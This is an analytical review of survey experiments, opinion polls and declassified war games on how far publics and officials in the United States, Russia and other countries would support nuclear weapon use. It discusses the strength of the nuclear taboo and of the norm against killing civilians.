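The 11-point difference between the first two rows is the best measure of respondents' aversion to the nuclear weapon itself, because the number of deaths was the same in both. That aversion was not enough to turn a majority against using the weapon.

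The study's best-known result is in the third row. Most people did not want to kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers, a ratio of 100 to one, but about 60 per cent would have approved if the president had done it. The Harvard Crimson (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that the small difference in approval between 100,000 and two million deaths was statistically insignificant but politically very significant.

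Preference is a better guide than approval to whether people have internalized the norm, while approval better indicates how far public opinion would restrain a leader. A person who would have chosen the invasion, but would still support a president who chose the bomb, may have moral doubts, but those doubts don't add to the penalty the president has to fear.

People also answer differently when asked about a general rule. Westberg (2017), in a commentary also titled *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, contrasts the results with a 2010 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. In that poll, 57 per cent said the United States should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack and 20 per cent said it should never use them, so 77 per cent rejected first use. Unless opinion changed a great deal in the next five years, more than a third of Americans must have rejected first use in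 principle but would have approved of it against Iran.

Sagan and Valentino also gave one group a way to end the war without invading or using the bomb. Truman had let the Japanese emperor keep his throne in 1945. Similarly, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would give up political power but remain a spiritual leader and escape prosecution for war crimes. Even with this option, 40.3 per cent chose the nuclear attack on 100,000 civilians, according to Preble, while 41.1 per cent chose the deal. Support for the bomb was about 16 points lower than when no settlement was offered.

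Sagan and Valentino call the survey a conservative test, because a questionnaire cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. They may be right that a real war would make people more willing to use the bomb. But respondents also did not have to see the results, and a public that approved of an attack at first might change its mind after a week of pictures from the burned city. This kind of survey cannot measure that change.

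The survey also does not predict how Americans would have judged a nuclear strike in the real war of 2026. In the survey's scenario, Iran attacked first and had already killed thousands of Americans, whereas in 2026 the United States and Israel began the war. Preble suspects that people would be less willing to support a massive attack if their country had started the fighting. Iran was also an unusually unpopular target. In a 2013 Gallup poll, nine out of ten Americans viewed it unfavourably.

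### Punishment and the killing of civilians

If respondents had cared only about saving American lives, the diplomatic deal should have been much more popular. Sagan and Valentino think the desire for retribution explains part of the difference. Americans who supported the death penalty for murder were significantly more likely to support using nuclear weapons against Iran, as were Republicans and older people. A large majority of those who favoured the nuclear attack said the Iranian people bore some responsibility for it because they had not overthrown their government. In explaining their answers, one respondent wrote "Kill the cockroaches," and others wrote that Iranians needed to be taught a lesson.

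Truman had given a similar reason. In a letter of 11 August 1945, he wrote that nobody was more disturbed by the use of atomic bombs than he was, but that the attack on Pearl Harbor and the murder of American prisoners had also greatly disturbed him.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a survey of nearly 3,000 Americans, found that people with strong punitive attitudes were particularly open to nuclear strikes when the scenario was framed in certain ways. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected number of American military deaths rose.

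These findings complicate the contrast between moral restraint and self-interest. Someone who wants to punish Iran is acting on a moral belief that favours using the bomb, so M in the formula would be negative for that person. Researchers therefore cannot conclude that people who approve of nuclear use have set morality aside, because those people may believe the attack is just.

The principle of noncombatant immunity restrained respondents even less than their aversion to nuclear weapons did. The conventional attack was also designed to kill 100,000 civilians to frighten Iran into surrender, and two thirds of respondents preferred it to the invasion. Sagan and Valentino describe public support for the principle as "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". The result casts doubt on the idea that Americans turned against the bombing of Hiroshima because they had come to see killing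 civilians as unacceptable.

Women were at least as willing as men to use nuclear weapons, and in some versions of the survey more willing, although polls about war usually find women less hawkish. Sagan suggests that many women want to protect their own country's soldiers, which makes them cautious about starting a war but more willing to kill foreign civilians once soldiers are in danger. The survey did not test this explanation directly.

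Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) asked a modified version of one of the study's questions in *The Stopping Power of Norms* and reached a more hopeful conclusion about Americans' respect for civilian life.

### Britain, France and Israel

Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, ran a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel to test whether Americans might be more hawkish than people in other Western democracies, as some scholars suspected. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and to target civilians. The French and the Americans were about equally willing, and the British were consistently the least willing.

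In all four countries, a majority or near-majority of respondents would support using nuclear weapons if they were more effective than conventional ones. Support fell as the number of civilians killed incidentally rose. Respondents who valued their compatriots' lives more highly than foreigners', or who were more inclined to retribution, were more hawkish. Dill and colleagues conclude that absolute prohibitions had little influence on opinion in any of these countries.

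The effect of civilian deaths partly contrasts with the Iran survey, in which approval was nearly the same for 100,000 deaths as for two million. People may react more to deaths that are a side effect of attacking a military target than to deaths that are the purpose of the attack. The number of deaths may matter little to those who are willing to accept the deliberate killing of civilians.

Norms may explain some of the differences between countries. Britain and France are both nuclear-armed democracies in the same alliance, yet British respondents were less willing than French ones to use the bomb. That could reflect a stronger norm in Britain or different feelings about war in general. All four countries surveyed have nuclear weapons. The norm may well be stronger in countries that could only be targets of a nuclear attack, which are most of the world.

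### When an ally uses the bomb

American officials have often worried more about foreign opinion than about their own voters. In 1950 NSC 68, a secret statement of American strategy, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that a larger share of people abroad would doubt that it was just. Dulles later said that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". The surveys described so far could not test such fears, because they asked people only about attacks by their own government.

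Schwartz therefore changed the country that used the bomb. He carried out four experiments in 2021, three with Americans and one with Indians, each with about 650 to 900 people. Most of the experiments adapted the laboratory scenario, replacing al-Qaeda with the Islamic State group, and respondents learned that the attack had destroyed the laboratory and killed 1,000 civilians. One used the scenario of a war with Iran, with a nuclear attack meant to kill 100,000 people.

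| Respondents and target | Attack by own country | Attack by ally or partner | Attack by another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, terrorist laboratory | 53.8% approved | France: 54.3% | Pakistan: 43.6%; Russia: 39.7% |
| Americans, Iranian city | 53.7% approved | Israel: 48.9% | Not tested |
| Indians, terrorist laboratory | 55.7% approved | United States: 54.5% | Pakistan: significantly lower |

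Americans approved of a French nuclear attack as readily as an American one, and Indians approved of an American attack about as readily as an Indian one. In none of the experiments did Schwartz find a statistically significant difference between approval of an attack by the respondents' own country and approval of one by its ally or partner. He explains this with a psychological theory that people support violence when they think it protects their own group, and he argues that allies belong to that group. Among Americans who thought the attack on the laboratory was ethical, 89 per cent approved of it, compared with 17 per cent of those who thought it unethical.

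Russia and Pakistan received much less support. To test whether this reflected a norm against nuclear use that applies to foreigners, Schwartz varied the weapon as well as the country in his fourth experiment. Approval of an American attack was 72.8 per cent if it was conventional and 62.9 per cent if it was nuclear. Approval of a Russian attack was 23.5 points lower than for an American one when both were conventional, and about 16 points lower when both were nuclear. Americans evidently disliked Russian attacks of any kind. By Schwartz's figures, Russia would have lost only two or three points of American approval by choosing a nuclear weapon over a conventional one.

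The American figures again show an aversion of about 10 points to the nuclear weapon itself, close to the 11 points in the Iran survey and the 7 points in the second Syrian experiment. The three studies used different questions and targets, so the similarity may be partly luck. Still, they suggest that calling a weapon nuclear loses an American president some support, but not most of it.

Schwartz's results for allies are less certain. Before collecting the data, he predicted in writing that people would judge an ally more harshly than their own government. The results contradicted that prediction, and he developed his present explanation afterward. It may be correct, but it has not yet passed a test that it could have failed. The groups were also small, at about 200 people each, so chance alone could shift the difference between two groups by nearly ten points. The laboratory experiment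 could therefore easily have missed a real penalty of five points. In the Iran experiment, approval was in fact 4.8 points lower for Israel than for the United States.

The scenarios also leave out the fear of becoming a battleground, which Eisenhower thought was behind the allies' objections in 1953. An American who reads about a French strike on a terrorist laboratory has no such fear. And governments can object even if their citizens might not. India, for example, warned Russia against nuclear use in 2022, although the two countries were close partners.

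The Iran experiment also found some evidence for the norm. Only about 43 per cent of respondents called the attack on the city ethical, so roughly one in ten must have approved of an American attack without calling it ethical. Only 40.1 per cent preferred an American nuclear attack to continuing the ground war, compared with 56 per cent in 2015. When the alternative was to withdraw all soldiers without victory, only about a third preferred a nuclear attack. Schwartz suggests that the norm may have become somewhat stronger since 2015, but two surveys are not enough to establish a trend.

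### What public tolerance says about leaders

Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering nuclear weapons in a major war. Schwartz argues that the evidence rules out an absolute taboo among the public, and that nuclear use is therefore more likely than most people assume. He wants leaders to avoid nuclear threats and arms races because they cannot count on voters to stop them from going further. But Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, accepts that part of the public holds a weaker norm. A large share of his respondents opposed a nuclear attack even though his scenarios stressed its benefits.

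Researchers chose such demanding scenarios because a norm's strength shows only when following it requires giving something up. Schwartz compares the norm against torture, which seemed secure in the United States until the attacks of September 2001 gave officials a reason to break it. The comparison is fair as a point about the public's limits, but it does not show how often a president would face a choice as stark as the one in the Iran survey.

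In earlier research, Schwartz and two colleagues tested whether people hide their support for using chemical or nuclear weapons, which would make surveys understate it. They found concealment for chemical weapons but not for nuclear ones. This is perhaps the most awkward result for the idea of a public taboo, because people who expected others to be shocked by their support would have had a reason to hide it.

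Even with the approval of 50 or 60 per cent of the public, a president who used nuclear weapons could face a large penalty. The surveys measure how many people object but provide little evidence of what those people would do. If 40 per cent of voters opposed an attack and a tenth of them joined protests, resigned from government posts or refused orders, the president would face a serious political crisis. The movement against nuclear testing in the 1950s had great influence although most people never joined it.

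The surveys are even weaker evidence about the norms that leaders hold. Rusk could oppose killing civilians whether or not most voters agreed with him. Majorities of Americans favoured using atomic weapons in Korea in late 1951, and many were ready to accept nuclear use in the Gulf War, yet neither Truman nor Bush used them. Fear of American voters therefore does not explain their restraint well. It could have come from their own beliefs, from officials and allies, or from the practical considerations that realists stress. Tannenwald has described the taboo as "increasingly an elite phenomenon", a claim that surveys of the public cannot refute.

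Schwartz answers that leaders and citizens may not be so different. He cites Joshua Kertzer's comparison of 162 pairs of experiments, in which a change to the scenario moved elites and the public in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. But the two groups could still have very different levels of support for nuclear use. In a hypothetical case, worse odds for a conventional strike might raise support for a nuclear one from 20 to 60 per cent among voters and from 2 to 6 per cent among officials.

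Leaders can also hold back because they wrongly believe that voters and allies would be horrified if they used nuclear weapons. Schwartz warns that these leaders may change their minds if they read that the public is more tolerant than they thought, so research that exposes the weakness of the norm could weaken it further.

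## Replies to the surveys and later experiments

Most critics of these surveys accept the figures but interpret them differently. They argue that the scenarios left out the law, the victims or other ways to end a war, and that a reaction to an invented news story may be a poor measure of a norm. Researchers have tested several of these objections by adding the missing element and checking whether people's answers changed.

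### Law, ethics and the victims

Carpenter and Montgomery repeated a key question from the Iran survey, in which 56 per cent of Americans had preferred a nuclear attack on a city to an invasion. Most respondents to that survey could choose only between those two options. When Carpenter and Montgomery let people answer in their own words, most rejected both and suggested negotiating, withdrawing or bombing military targets. According to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches, many could not believe their country would consider attacking a city full of civilians, and called the idea un-American.

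The 56 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast of what Americans would ask for in a war with Iran. But Sagan and Valentino deliberately left out the easier options, and about 40 per cent of the group that was offered a diplomatic settlement still chose the bomb. The two teams disagree mainly about how often a president would have only two options.

Carpenter and Montgomery also asked some respondents about law and ethics before asking about the attack. These respondents were much less likely to approve of it, regardless of what they knew about the law or whether they agreed with the norm against attacking civilians. More than 80 per cent of the sample agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. Those who agreed were less likely to approve of the attack, as were those familiar with the Geneva Conventions, though both groups may have differed from the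 rest in other ways.

The order of the questions also matters in the other direction. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020), in *Breaking Bad?*, found that people were much more likely to call the bombing of civilians legal if they had just considered the Iran scenario, so a short questionnaire can apparently strengthen or weaken respect for the rule.

Montgomery concludes that "norms matter when they are invoked". This is encouraging for campaigners, but it fits poorly with the idea of a taboo, which people are supposed to obey without being reminded. However, a scenario in which nobody mentions the law is not neutral either. Critics were talking about war crimes within hours of Trump's threat against Iranian civilization in April 2026. A president who wanted to use the bomb would also make a case to the public, starting with the number of dead soldiers. Sagan and Valentino replied to Carpenter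 and Montgomery in the same issue of the journal, in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* The two sides agreed at least that they wanted to learn how to strengthen such norms.

These results support noncombatant immunity, the norm against killing civilians, more directly than they support the nuclear taboo, because a person who objects to destroying a city should object equally to destroying it with conventional bombs.

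Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells tested whether people approve of nuclear attacks because they do not picture the results. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022) summarizes the two experiments they ran in 2018 with representative samples of Americans. In one, some respondents read vivid descriptions of what an attack does to people and buildings. In the other, some learned how likely the enemy was to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Both kinds of information reduced support for a nuclear strike.

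The vivid descriptions made respondents more sympathetic to the victims and less inclined to blame them for their government's actions. They also seem to have made some respondents think about a similar attack on their own country. The descriptions thus strengthened both a moral and a selfish reason to oppose a strike, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Respondents were also more willing to support a strike when the president made the decision than when they had to make it themselves, though vivid information reduced this deference. The deference is consistent with the gap between approval and preference in the Iran survey.

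Koch and Wells concluded that "the nuclear taboo, if it exists, is fragile", because without vivid information large numbers of Americans, sometimes a majority, were willing to support a nuclear attack. Like Paul, they preferred to speak of a tradition of non-use. But their results support the idea that pictures from a bombed city could turn the public against an attack it had first approved.

### Twenty strikes on a factory

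Most earlier surveys compared a nuclear attack with a single conventional alternative. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, included six types of weapon. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 Americans to imagine that Japan was fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian factory that made weapons for warships. The strike could use cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had a 65 or 95 per cent chance of success and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

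These features can be combined in 72 ways. A computer drew combinations at random to make ten pairs of strikes for each person, who rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval) and chose one from each pair. Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because the combinations were random, the nuclear strikes were on average as deadly and as reliable as the conventional ones. Any difference in their average ratings must therefore come from the weapon and whatever people associate with it.

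Suppose one pair consists of a nuclear strike with a 95 per cent chance of success and a conventional strike with a 65 per cent chance. Both hit Russia and kill "many" people. Allison and colleagues estimated how much each feature raises or lowers the average rating, and their estimates can be added up for each strike.

| | Nuclear, 95% | Conventional, 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (conventional, Russian target, 65%, "some" deaths) | 2.84 | 2.84 |
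| Nuclear weapon | −0.91 | – |
| Better chance of success | +0.18 | – |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Predicted rating | 1.78 | 2.51 |

Respondents preferred the less reliable conventional strike by a wide margin. A 30-point advantage in reliability offset only about a fifth of the support that the nuclear strike lost by being nuclear. Respondents said that casualties influenced them most, with 71 per cent calling casualties very important, compared with 58 per cent for the type of weapon. Yet their ratings fell more when the weapon changed from conventional to nuclear (0.91) than when the deaths rose from "some" to "a massive amount" (0.57).

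When people had to choose between a nuclear strike with a high chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a moderate chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time. That leaves 24 per cent for the nuclear strike, which is a little puzzling. Respondents chose nuclear strikes over randomly selected alternatives 32.7 per cent of the time, and they should have chosen a nuclear strike more often than that when it was also the more reliable option. The ratings are probably a safer guide than the 76 per cent figure because they draw on every strike people saw.

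### Why equal casualties matter

If two strikes would kill the same number of people and are equally likely to succeed, as in the 2013 and 2017 surveys, neither noncombatant immunity nor military usefulness is a reason to prefer one weapon. If people still prefer the conventional strike, that is evidence that they object to nuclear weapons themselves, as Tannenwald's account predicts.

The comparison has a weakness in this case, because "many" is not a number. A respondent may imagine more deaths from a nuclear strike that kills "many" than from a conventional one. The ratings suggest that some people did, since the nuclear strike's disadvantage fell from 1.11 points when the strikes killed "some" people to 0.91 when they killed "many" and 0.70 when they killed "a massive amount". People may not have believed that a nuclear weapon would kill only "some". But the deadliest strikes also had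 ratings close to the bottom of the scale, which left less room for a difference between nuclear and conventional strikes.

Fear of retaliation is another possible explanation, since China and Russia could reply with nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues asked respondents how likely China was to make a significant counterattack. Most expected one whatever the weapon, including 87.1 per cent after a conventional strike and 87.6 per cent after a chemical one, so p, the chance of retaliation in the formula used earlier, hardly varied. Respondents were 4.9 percentage points less likely to expect a counterattack after a nuclear strike than after a biological one, yet they disliked the nuclear strike more.

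However, the experiment did not measure how severe respondents expected the counterattack to be. They may have expected China to answer a conventional strike with conventional missiles and a nuclear strike with nuclear weapons, which would make R, the cost of the reply, far higher for the nuclear strike. The experiment also did not hold F, the precedent cost, constant. The aversion it measured may therefore combine a moral objection to nuclear weapons with fear of a nuclear reply and worry about the precedent for later wars.

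### The stronger stigma on gas

Allison and colleagues found that Americans disliked nuclear weapons most, followed by biological, chemical and cluster weapons. They acknowledge that Michal Smetana and co-authors reached a different ranking in 2023, with chemical weapons at the bottom.

Smetana and his co-authors asked 2,350 Americans and Britons about a war in which their countries were invading North Korea and losing many soldiers. In the scenario, American air strikes had already destroyed North Korea's ability to use nuclear or chemical weapons. Forty-three per cent approved of a conventional bombing campaign, 21 per cent of nuclear strikes and 14 per cent of chemical strikes. Chemical strikes had less support even though respondents knew that nuclear weapons would kill more people. In a follow-up survey, most people called the two kinds of weapon equally unethical, but respondents were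 more than twice as likely to associate chemical weapons as nuclear weapons with "rogue states", and they associated nuclear weapons with modern, powerful countries.

Allison and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ because their own scenario did not bring rogue states to mind. The risk of retaliation may matter more. Using a nuclear weapon against China or Russia invites a nuclear reply, which would lead respondents to rank nuclear weapons below chemical ones, whereas the disarmed North Korea could not reply with nuclear weapons. A survey that used the same wording for an armed and a disarmed enemy could test this. Neither gap is large. In the later study, respondents rated nuclear strikes only 0.18 points below chemical ones.

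The Korean experiment is in some ways the better evidence on the nuclear taboo itself. It removed the enemy's ability to retaliate, and approval was still 22 points lower for nuclear strikes than for conventional bombing. The number of deaths respondents imagined is unlikely to explain this gap, because approval hardly changed when the estimate of civilian deaths rose from 25,000–40,000 to 100,000–160,000. Respondents may still have worried about setting a precedent. The result for gas also suggests that a weapon's stigma can depend on who people think uses it as well as on what it does.

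### When a longer menu favours the bomb

Allison and colleagues think Americans may be less tolerant of nuclear use when they have several non-nuclear alternatives. Adding a second nuclear option can make them more tolerant of it.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* gave Americans the Iran scenario in the autumn of 2024. One group chose between continuing the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians, and 27.6 per cent preferred the strike. They later learned of another target, where the bomb would kill 100,000. Support for a nuclear strike rose to 40.0 per cent, nearly all of it for the less deadly one. One of the 169 people who switched from the ground war to the bomb wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain", because 100,000 deaths seemed so much better than two million.

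Being asked twice does not explain the rise. Another group saw the strike that killed 100,000 first and the deadlier one later, and its total support for nuclear use barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent. Both groups ended with the same three options, but their support differed by about eight points because of what they had read earlier. This is a reason for caution about any single percentage from such a survey. It is also relevant to the Pentagon's wish to give presidents more limited nuclear options, since an adviser who presents a small strike beside a huge one may make the small one look moderate.

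The same experiment varied how many American soldiers the ground war would kill. Support for the strike that killed 100,000 civilians was 13.8 per cent when the scenario gave no figure for military deaths and 50 per cent when it predicted 40,000. When it predicted only 100, more than a fifth of respondents still preferred a nuclear strike. Women supported nuclear strikes more than men did whenever the scenario gave a number of American deaths, and less than men when it did not. This supports Sagan's guess that women's apparent hawkishness in the Iran survey came from a wish to protect soldiers.

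### Opinions and reactions

People reject nuclear use much more firmly in ordinary opinion polls than in experiments that present them with a scenario. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, report a representative survey of Italians in which 81 per cent considered nuclear weapons fundamentally different from conventional ones and always wrong to use. They argue that polls and experiments do not contradict each other, because a poll records a considered, abstract opinion while a scenario is designed to provoke an emotional reaction.

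The difference is probably not between reason and emotion. Koch and Wells thought people supported nuclear strikes because the scenarios were not vivid enough, and the respondent who considered 100,000 deaths a good trade was comparing numbers. The scenarios may arouse sympathy for the American soldiers, whom the reader is invited to save, but not for the foreign civilians, who appear only as a number.

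Battistelli and Farruggia make another distinction that may explain more. Some opponents of nuclear weapons are deontologists, who think using them is wrong in itself, and others are consequentialists, who think it is wrong because of the results. Both can honestly tell a pollster that using nuclear weapons is always wrong, but the consequentialist's answer is partly a prediction that the results will always be terrible. If an experimenter stipulates that the bomb will end the war and save 20,000 soldiers, that prediction may no longer apply, and the consequentialist can support using the bomb without abandoning a principle.

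The gap between what people think is right and what they would approve also appears when a survey question merely mentions an attacked ally, without telling a story. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* is based on a June 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries. Forty-five per cent strongly disagreed that nuclear use could be morally justified, and another 20 per cent somewhat disagreed. Yet 53 per cent would approve if the United States used nuclear weapons to answer a conventional attack on an ally, which would be first use. Because 65 and 53 per cent add up to 118 per cent, at least 18 per cent of respondents must have held both views.

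Unlike the four-country study of nuclear-armed democracies, this survey also covers countries without nuclear weapons, which helps to test whether the norm is stronger there. The share who strongly disagreed that nuclear use could be moral was 70 per cent in Slovakia, 62 per cent in Italy and 61 per cent in Mexico, against 44 per cent in Britain, 38 per cent in the United States, 28 per cent in China and 25 per cent in India. But it was also low in some countries without nuclear weapons, including Indonesia (26 per cent) and Nigeria (27 per cent). Both have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons, so a government's position at the United Nations is evidently a poor predictor of what its citizens believe.

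Abstract opinions matter even if a scenario can override them. Before a crisis, they affect whom people vote for, which treaties they support and what politicians think they can say. During a crisis, approval of a particular attack is closer to what a leader would want to know. The 81 per cent and the 56 per cent can both be accurate, but neither should be used in place of the other.

### Russian opinion since 2021

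Many people feared that Russia's threats over Ukraine would make nuclear use seem more normal, especially to Russians. Smetana and Onderco's *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* (2023) provides a baseline, since its experiment took place before the invasion. The experiment presented Russians with a hypothetical war with NATO in the Baltics that Russia was about to lose. Participants were significantly more averse to a nuclear strike than to a similar conventional one.

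In *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Smetana and Onderco (2024) report a follow-up survey of a representative sample of 1,600 people, conducted in June 2024 with the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organization. Twenty-nine per cent would have agreed with a limited nuclear strike on NATO, compared with 28 per cent in 2021. Support was about as low for a strike on a military target in Ukraine, even though the alternative was to lose Crimea. Thirty-six per cent would have accepted a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea.

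Smetana and Onderco infer from the Ukrainian scenario that fear of NATO's nuclear weapons is not the only reason Russians object to using nuclear weapons, since NATO's do not protect Ukraine. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the United States had warned of catastrophic consequences if Russia used a nuclear weapon there.

Russian support for nuclear use may have stayed stable because two changes cancelled each other out, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, which summarizes the study's 2025 journal version. The idea of nuclear use had become more normal in Russian society, but people had also become more worried about retaliation by NATO. If so, M had fallen and pR had risen, and deterrence was doing more, and the norm less, to keep support at 29 per cent. Support could then grow if Russians came to believe that NATO would not respond.

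Levada's ordinary polls show larger swings. In November 2022, 69 per cent of Russians said that using a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine would never be justified, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Levada later tracked the share who thought using nuclear weapons in the conflict could be justified.

| Date | Nuclear use justified |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 39% |
| June 2025 | 24% |
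| June 2026 | 29% |

Levada Center's *Conflict with Ukraine* (2025) describes the change up to June 2025 as a significant decrease. Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026) reports that the November figure was the highest of the war. That month, Ukraine first fired American long-range missiles into Russia and Putin approved the new nuclear doctrine. The fall of 15 points within seven months suggests that these opinions change with events. The experiments would have missed the swing, since Smetana and Onderco's second survey was five months before the peak. In June 2026, 60 per cent still thought nuclear use could not be justified.

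An article in Russia.Post suggests why Russian aversion to nuclear use may have deep roots. Soviet citizens heard constantly about the horrors of Hiroshima because the bombing was a standard argument against the United States. They saw nuclear use as something the enemy had done and their own side would not do, much as people in the West associate poison gas with rogue states. Cold War propaganda may therefore have left Russians with a real norm against using nuclear weapons.

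### Opinion in the United States and elsewhere

In surveys by Carpenter's research group, the share of Americans who think nuclear use in the abstract violates international law has stayed at 83 per cent since 2017. Soldiers and veterans are about as likely as other Americans to call it unlawful when the target is a populated area. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the share of soldiers and veterans who would limit nuclear use to "extreme and limited circumstances", instead of leaving it to the president's discretion, rose from 48 to 61 per cent. The share who wanted no use at all stayed at 21 per cent. A real crisis seems to have made soldiers and veterans more cautious, though the United States was not facing defeat.

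It is harder to find a trend in the answers to scenarios, because later researchers changed the wording and used different panels of respondents.

*Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2026) was designed to solve this problem. It repeated selected pre-2022 experiments with 13,200 people in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India, and compared the old and new answers statistically. The researchers presented the work at a conference on 4 June 2026, but the published abstract gives no results. Until those appear, the Russian experiments are the clearest comparison of the same scenario before and after the invasion, and they show no overall change.

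### What design does not explain

Much of the disagreement over how many people would support nuclear use comes from how the studies were designed. Majorities supported it when the enemy had no nuclear weapons, the bomb offered a clear advantage, and the only alternative was a ground war with heavy losses or a less reliable strike. Support was lower when the enemy could retaliate, when respondents had other choices, or when they had just thought about the law.

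Some of the gap remains unexplained. The Korean scenario had a disarmed enemy and heavy losses among the invading troops, yet only 21 per cent of its American and British respondents approved of nuclear strikes. Even if everyone who approved was American, that would be at most about 42 per cent of the Americans. In the same year, nearly 54 per cent of Schwartz's American respondents approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city. The difference may be due to the wording of the benefits or to Americans' hostility towards Iran, but nobody has tested the two scenarios side by side.

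No one has cleanly separated moral objections from fear of setting a precedent. A researcher could try by asking respondents about a nuclear strike that would stay secret forever and so could not set a precedent. Only those who had internalized the norm should still object, though many respondents might not believe the strike would stay secret.

Averages also cannot show how many people would reject nuclear use in every case, since a moderate aversion in everyone and an absolute one in a minority can produce the same figure. Allison and colleagues' respondents rated an average of three or four nuclear strikes each, so a researcher could count those who never approved of one. But the count would include people who disapproved of every strike, whatever the weapon.

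The dispute is partly about the word "taboo". Koch and Wells stop short of calling the norm a taboo, and Allison and colleagues found no weapon that the public rejects in every case, so these replies do not support the strict version that Press, Sagan and Valentino disputed. They do show that the aversion to nuclear use is often larger than the early surveys suggested, and that arguments and information can strengthen it. How much this would restrain a president depends on when the law and the victims are discussed. An American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting the public, so public debate about them might begin only after the weapon had exploded. Before then, they would matter only if the president or someone else involved in the decision brought them up.

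## Officials and language models in simulated nuclear crises

Officials, not voters, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they often leave little record of their reasons. War games can partly substitute for that record. In a political-military game, officials play the leaders of countries in an invented crisis, choose their moves over several rounds and then discuss their reasons.

### American war games, 1958–1972

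Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the declassified records of games that simulated nuclear crises and found that the players decided not to launch nuclear attacks. The 26 games were held from 1958 to 1972, and the players' opponents included both nuclear and non-nuclear states (Ludvik, 2019, *Article Review 120*). Some players, such as McGeorge Bundy, also advised presidents in real crises.

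The games were serious exercises. The *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* describes a week of play in July 1965 by officers up to the rank of major general and civilians of similar standing. The *SIGMA I-66 Game Documentation* covers a game with more senior players, held in the Pentagon the following year. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that it showed how realistic Schelling's games were. According to the Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*, teams in games about Vietnam ruled out an American nuclear attack and then got stuck in a war with no plausible path to victory.

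Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reasons not to use nuclear weapons. Each corresponds roughly to a term in the earlier formula.

| Reason | Games in which players mentioned it | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 12 | pR, the expected cost of retaliation |
| Practicality | 9 | G, because the gain is low |
| Reputation | 8 | S, the social penalty |
| Ethics | 3 | M, moral refusal |
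| Precedent | 1 | F, the precedent cost |

Ludvik concludes that the games show a notable lack of support for the nuclear taboo, which is fair if a taboo means personal moral conviction. But Goddard and Larkin note that Pauly's players worried about seeming "warmongering", and they could get that reputation only if other people disapproved of nuclear use. If concern for reputation counts as well as ethics, players appealed to a norm, directly or indirectly, in 8 to 11 of the 26 games, depending on how many games featured both reasons.

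Players never gave reputation, ethics or precedent as their only reason for not using nuclear weapons. They mentioned deterrence alone in five games and practicality alone in one. Ludvik therefore thinks the records cannot show whether concern for reputation would have been enough to prevent nuclear use. The records also do not show that this concern was necessary, as Tannenwald claims the taboo was.

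A game called DETEX was designed to make small nuclear weapons attractive and their use low in risk, but the players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. In another game, EPSILON 72, nobody would assure the group that nuclear use would not escalate the conflict, or that any political objective would be worth the escalation. The burden of proof fell on anyone who favoured using the weapons, but the players' doubts concerned escalation and usefulness rather than morality.

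Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. For example, he would have put EPSILON 72 under practicality as well as deterrence. Players may also have had moral objections but given practical reasons, as Dyson's group did. Arguments about precedent may be nearly absent because a game has no later war in which a precedent could do harm.

In other games, people with expertise did use nuclear weapons, particularly when they were losing. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) relays an account of a 1983 game, whose participants included Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, in which NATO responded to a Soviet chemical and biological attack in Germany with small nuclear weapons. A more recent series of games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, described in a think-tank report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), also included nuclear use, mostly by players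 leading China who faced conventional defeat.

### Whether officials follow the public

Officials seem to be more cautious than other people. Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less restrained than Pauly's officials. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) found in parallel survey experiments that military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant than the American public to support nuclear use. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf) also found substantial differences between elites and the public.

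Members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons gave answers closer to those of Logan's officers. They may have understood the dangers better or spent more time among people who condemn nuclear use.

Greater caution does not make officials indifferent to public opinion. For *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), Herzog and three co-authors surveyed British members of parliament and American and British government employees in policy roles. They varied how much public support for a nuclear strike the participants read about, in three scenarios summarized in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?*

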